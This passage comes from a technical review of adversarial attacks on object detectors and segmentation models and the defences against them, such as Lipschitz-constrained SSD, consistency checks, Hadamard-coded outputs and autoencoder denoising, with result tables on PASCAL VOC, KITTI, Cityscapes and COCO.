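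The next table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with the same $L_2$ budget of 5. SLipSSD is a version with looser limits. "Class" and "box" are PGD attacks on the class and box losses, and the last three columns are TOG attacks.

| Detector | Clean | Class | Box | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
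| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 |
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD with MTD | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

On its own, SLipSSD lost almost as much clean mAP as MTD and was far less robust. The stricter LipSSD was more robust but scored only 56.6% mAP on clean images. At a smaller attack budget of 3, it scored between 16.6% and 52.0% under attack.

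Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with MTD and report gains of up to 15 points on attacks not used in training. Only the mislabelling attack showed a gain that large. The gains on the other three unseen attacks were between 1.6 and 5.2 points, and the combination did slightly worse on the two attacks used in training. It's doubtful that the combination is more robust overall, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and under the strongest of the six for each detector, the combination kept 13.2%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary SSD with MTD.

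The results look better on two specialised datasets. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, LipSSD scored 76.8% on clean images, compared with 79.8% for SSD. Under the six attacks at an $L_2$ budget of 1, LipSSD kept at least 65.3%, while SSD fell to between 20.9% and 34.8%. On LARD, a dataset of runways seen from the air, both models scored about 95% on clean images, but the attack on the box loss cut LipSSD's score to 20.3%.

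These budgets are tiny, though. The images were 1024 pixels square, so a budget of 1 allows a typical change of 0.14 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values would round more than nine tenths of the entries in such a perturbation to zero. At a budget of 3, the attack on the box loss lowered mAP on KITTI to 48.9% for LipSSD and 7.0% for SSD.

A similar redesign of FCOS also improved robustness on both datasets, which suggests the approach isn't specific to SSD. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the trained detector runs at normal speed. One likely reason for the lower accuracy on PASCAL VOC is that the constraints rule out ordinary pretrained backbones.

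### Flagging attacked images

Some defences try to flag attacked images without correcting the model's errors. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the defence rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

Chen and colleagues compare the output of a detector with that of an instance segmentation model. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and an IoU above 0.5. If the detector reports $N_{\mathrm{det}}$ objects, the segmentation model reports $N_{\mathrm{seg}}$, and $M$ of them match, the consistency score works out to

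$$C = \frac{2M}{N_{\mathrm{det}} + N_{\mathrm{seg}}}.$$

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A system flags the image if the score is below a chosen threshold.

In tests on 30 pairs of models, with attacks at 16/255 that targeted one model of each pair, the AUC was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. Surprisingly, pairs with similar architectures and backbones worked best. Attacks transferred well between these models but produced different false objects in each, so the outputs disagreed.

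Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, which few papers in this literature do. One attack raised both models' losses at once. Another added a term that rewards similar candidate boxes in the two models. Judging by the clean scores, these tests probably used a RetinaNet and a Mask R-CNN with different backbones rather than the best pair.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average consistency |
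|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation model only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both models, with similar outputs | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack ruined both models' outputs, and the defence still had an AUC of 95% when the attack gave the most weight to similarity. This is encouraging, but a stronger attack may be possible. This one compares candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression instead of targeting the consistency score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its loss could be improved.

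An attack that hides a single object could be harder to catch. Suppose both models find the same ten objects, and an attack hides one pedestrian from the detector without disturbing anything else. Nine objects still match, so the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If the attack hides the pedestrian from both models, the score is 1. The tests used attacks designed to damage the whole output, so they don't show how well the defence would catch an attack on one object.

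Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, look for contradictions within a single model. Their model predicts a string of bits instead of one output per class, and each class has its own codeword. In a Hadamard code, any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits.

With four classes, the codewords are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001. If the model predicts 1010, the output matches the second class's codeword exactly. If an attack changes the last bit, the model predicts 1011, which isn't a codeword and is equally close to the first, second and fourth. Decoding it gives raw class values of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which can't be probabilities because one is negative. The nearest valid probabilities are (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), and the absolute differences between the two lists add up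 to 1. For an exact codeword, the total is 0.

The simplest version of the defence averages this total over all pixels or objects. Two other versions train a small network on clean images to estimate how much contradiction is normal at each level of confidence, because uncertain predictions contain more contradictions even in clean images. All three versions need only one pass through the main model, and accuracy on clean images stays close to normal on most datasets.

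For a SegFormer on Cityscapes, the best version detected attacks and noise with an AUC of 80.2%, averaged over all types and strengths. This average understates how well it detects attacks that damage the whole segmentation map, because it includes weak random noise that hardly affects the model. For PGD alone, the AUC was 96.1%. For a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, the best version had an overall AUC of 74.4%. On ADE20K, every method tested performed close to random guessing.

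A practical system also needs a low rate of false alarms. At 30 images per second, a 5% false alarm rate on clean images means 90 false alarms a minute. The next table shows how many attacked images the defence caught at that 5% rate, averaged over all attack strengths.

| Task and attack | AUC | Attacked images caught |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, PGD | 96.1% | 82.5% |
| Segmentation, hiding cars | 75.9% | 31.9% |
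| Detection, mislabelling | 93.8% | 81.9% |
| Detection, vanishing | 70.6% | 1.7% |

The defence is weakest against vanishing attacks, which hide objects and may be the most dangerous attacks on a road. When these attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, the defence did worse than flagging 5% of images at random would. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that the attacked detector predicts background with high confidence, so its output contains few contradictions.

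Their attackers followed gradients through the model, but none tried to avoid the warning by reducing the contradictions. An attacker could probably do this fairly easily, because every decoding step is differentiable and the size of the contradictions could be added to the loss. One result also suggests that attacks can avoid the warning. The AUC for PGD fell from 99.9% to 91.9% as attack strength rose from 4 to 16, perhaps because a strong attack can push pixels to a wrong but valid codeword.

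### Cleaning the image first

A denoising defence tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), Song, Kim and colleagues put a small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5 to compress and rebuild each image. They trained the autoencoder only on clean images and tested it on 999 COCO photographs with vehicles.

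| Images | mAP, averaged | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Perturbed | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Perturbed, then cleaned | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered only 0.6 of the 12.5 points lost on the averaged score. At the stricter IoU threshold it lowered the score slightly, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail. They didn't run clean images through the autoencoder, so the results don't show how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

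The test was also easy, because the perturbation was Perlin noise, a pattern from computer graphics, and the attacker used no gradients from either network. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test gradient attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Such an attacker could run PGD through the autoencoder and detector as a single network. Adaptive attackers have defeated preprocessing defences in related work on latency attacks.

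### Recent tests of undefended models

Most detectors and segmentation models in use have none of these defences. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* evaluates 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors under adversarial attacks and ordinary image corruptions and reports systematic weaknesses even in state-of-the-art models.

Chen and colleagues found a similar result in smaller tests on driving images. Forty steps of PGD at 16/255 reduced the mAP of all eleven models, including three with transformer backbones, to 2.8% or less. A newer backbone therefore gave little protection against an attacker with full access.

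Scores at smaller budgets are harder to interpret. Under the same attack, the Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored as follows.

| Budget (0–255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 30.2 | 28.4 | 25.4 | 18.7 | 4.2 | 0.18 |

At 1/255, this detector kept 94% of its clean score, while the ordinary PSPNet on Cityscapes kept none. The detector may have done better because the attack on it was weaker, rather than because detectors are naturally more robust than segmentation models. At 8/255, that attack left the detector with 14% of its clean score, whereas TOG's vanishing attack left another Faster R-CNN with 0.2% at about the same budget. The comparison is rough because the datasets and backbones differed, but an attack as strong as those now available for segmentation might well lower the detector's scores at small budgets too.
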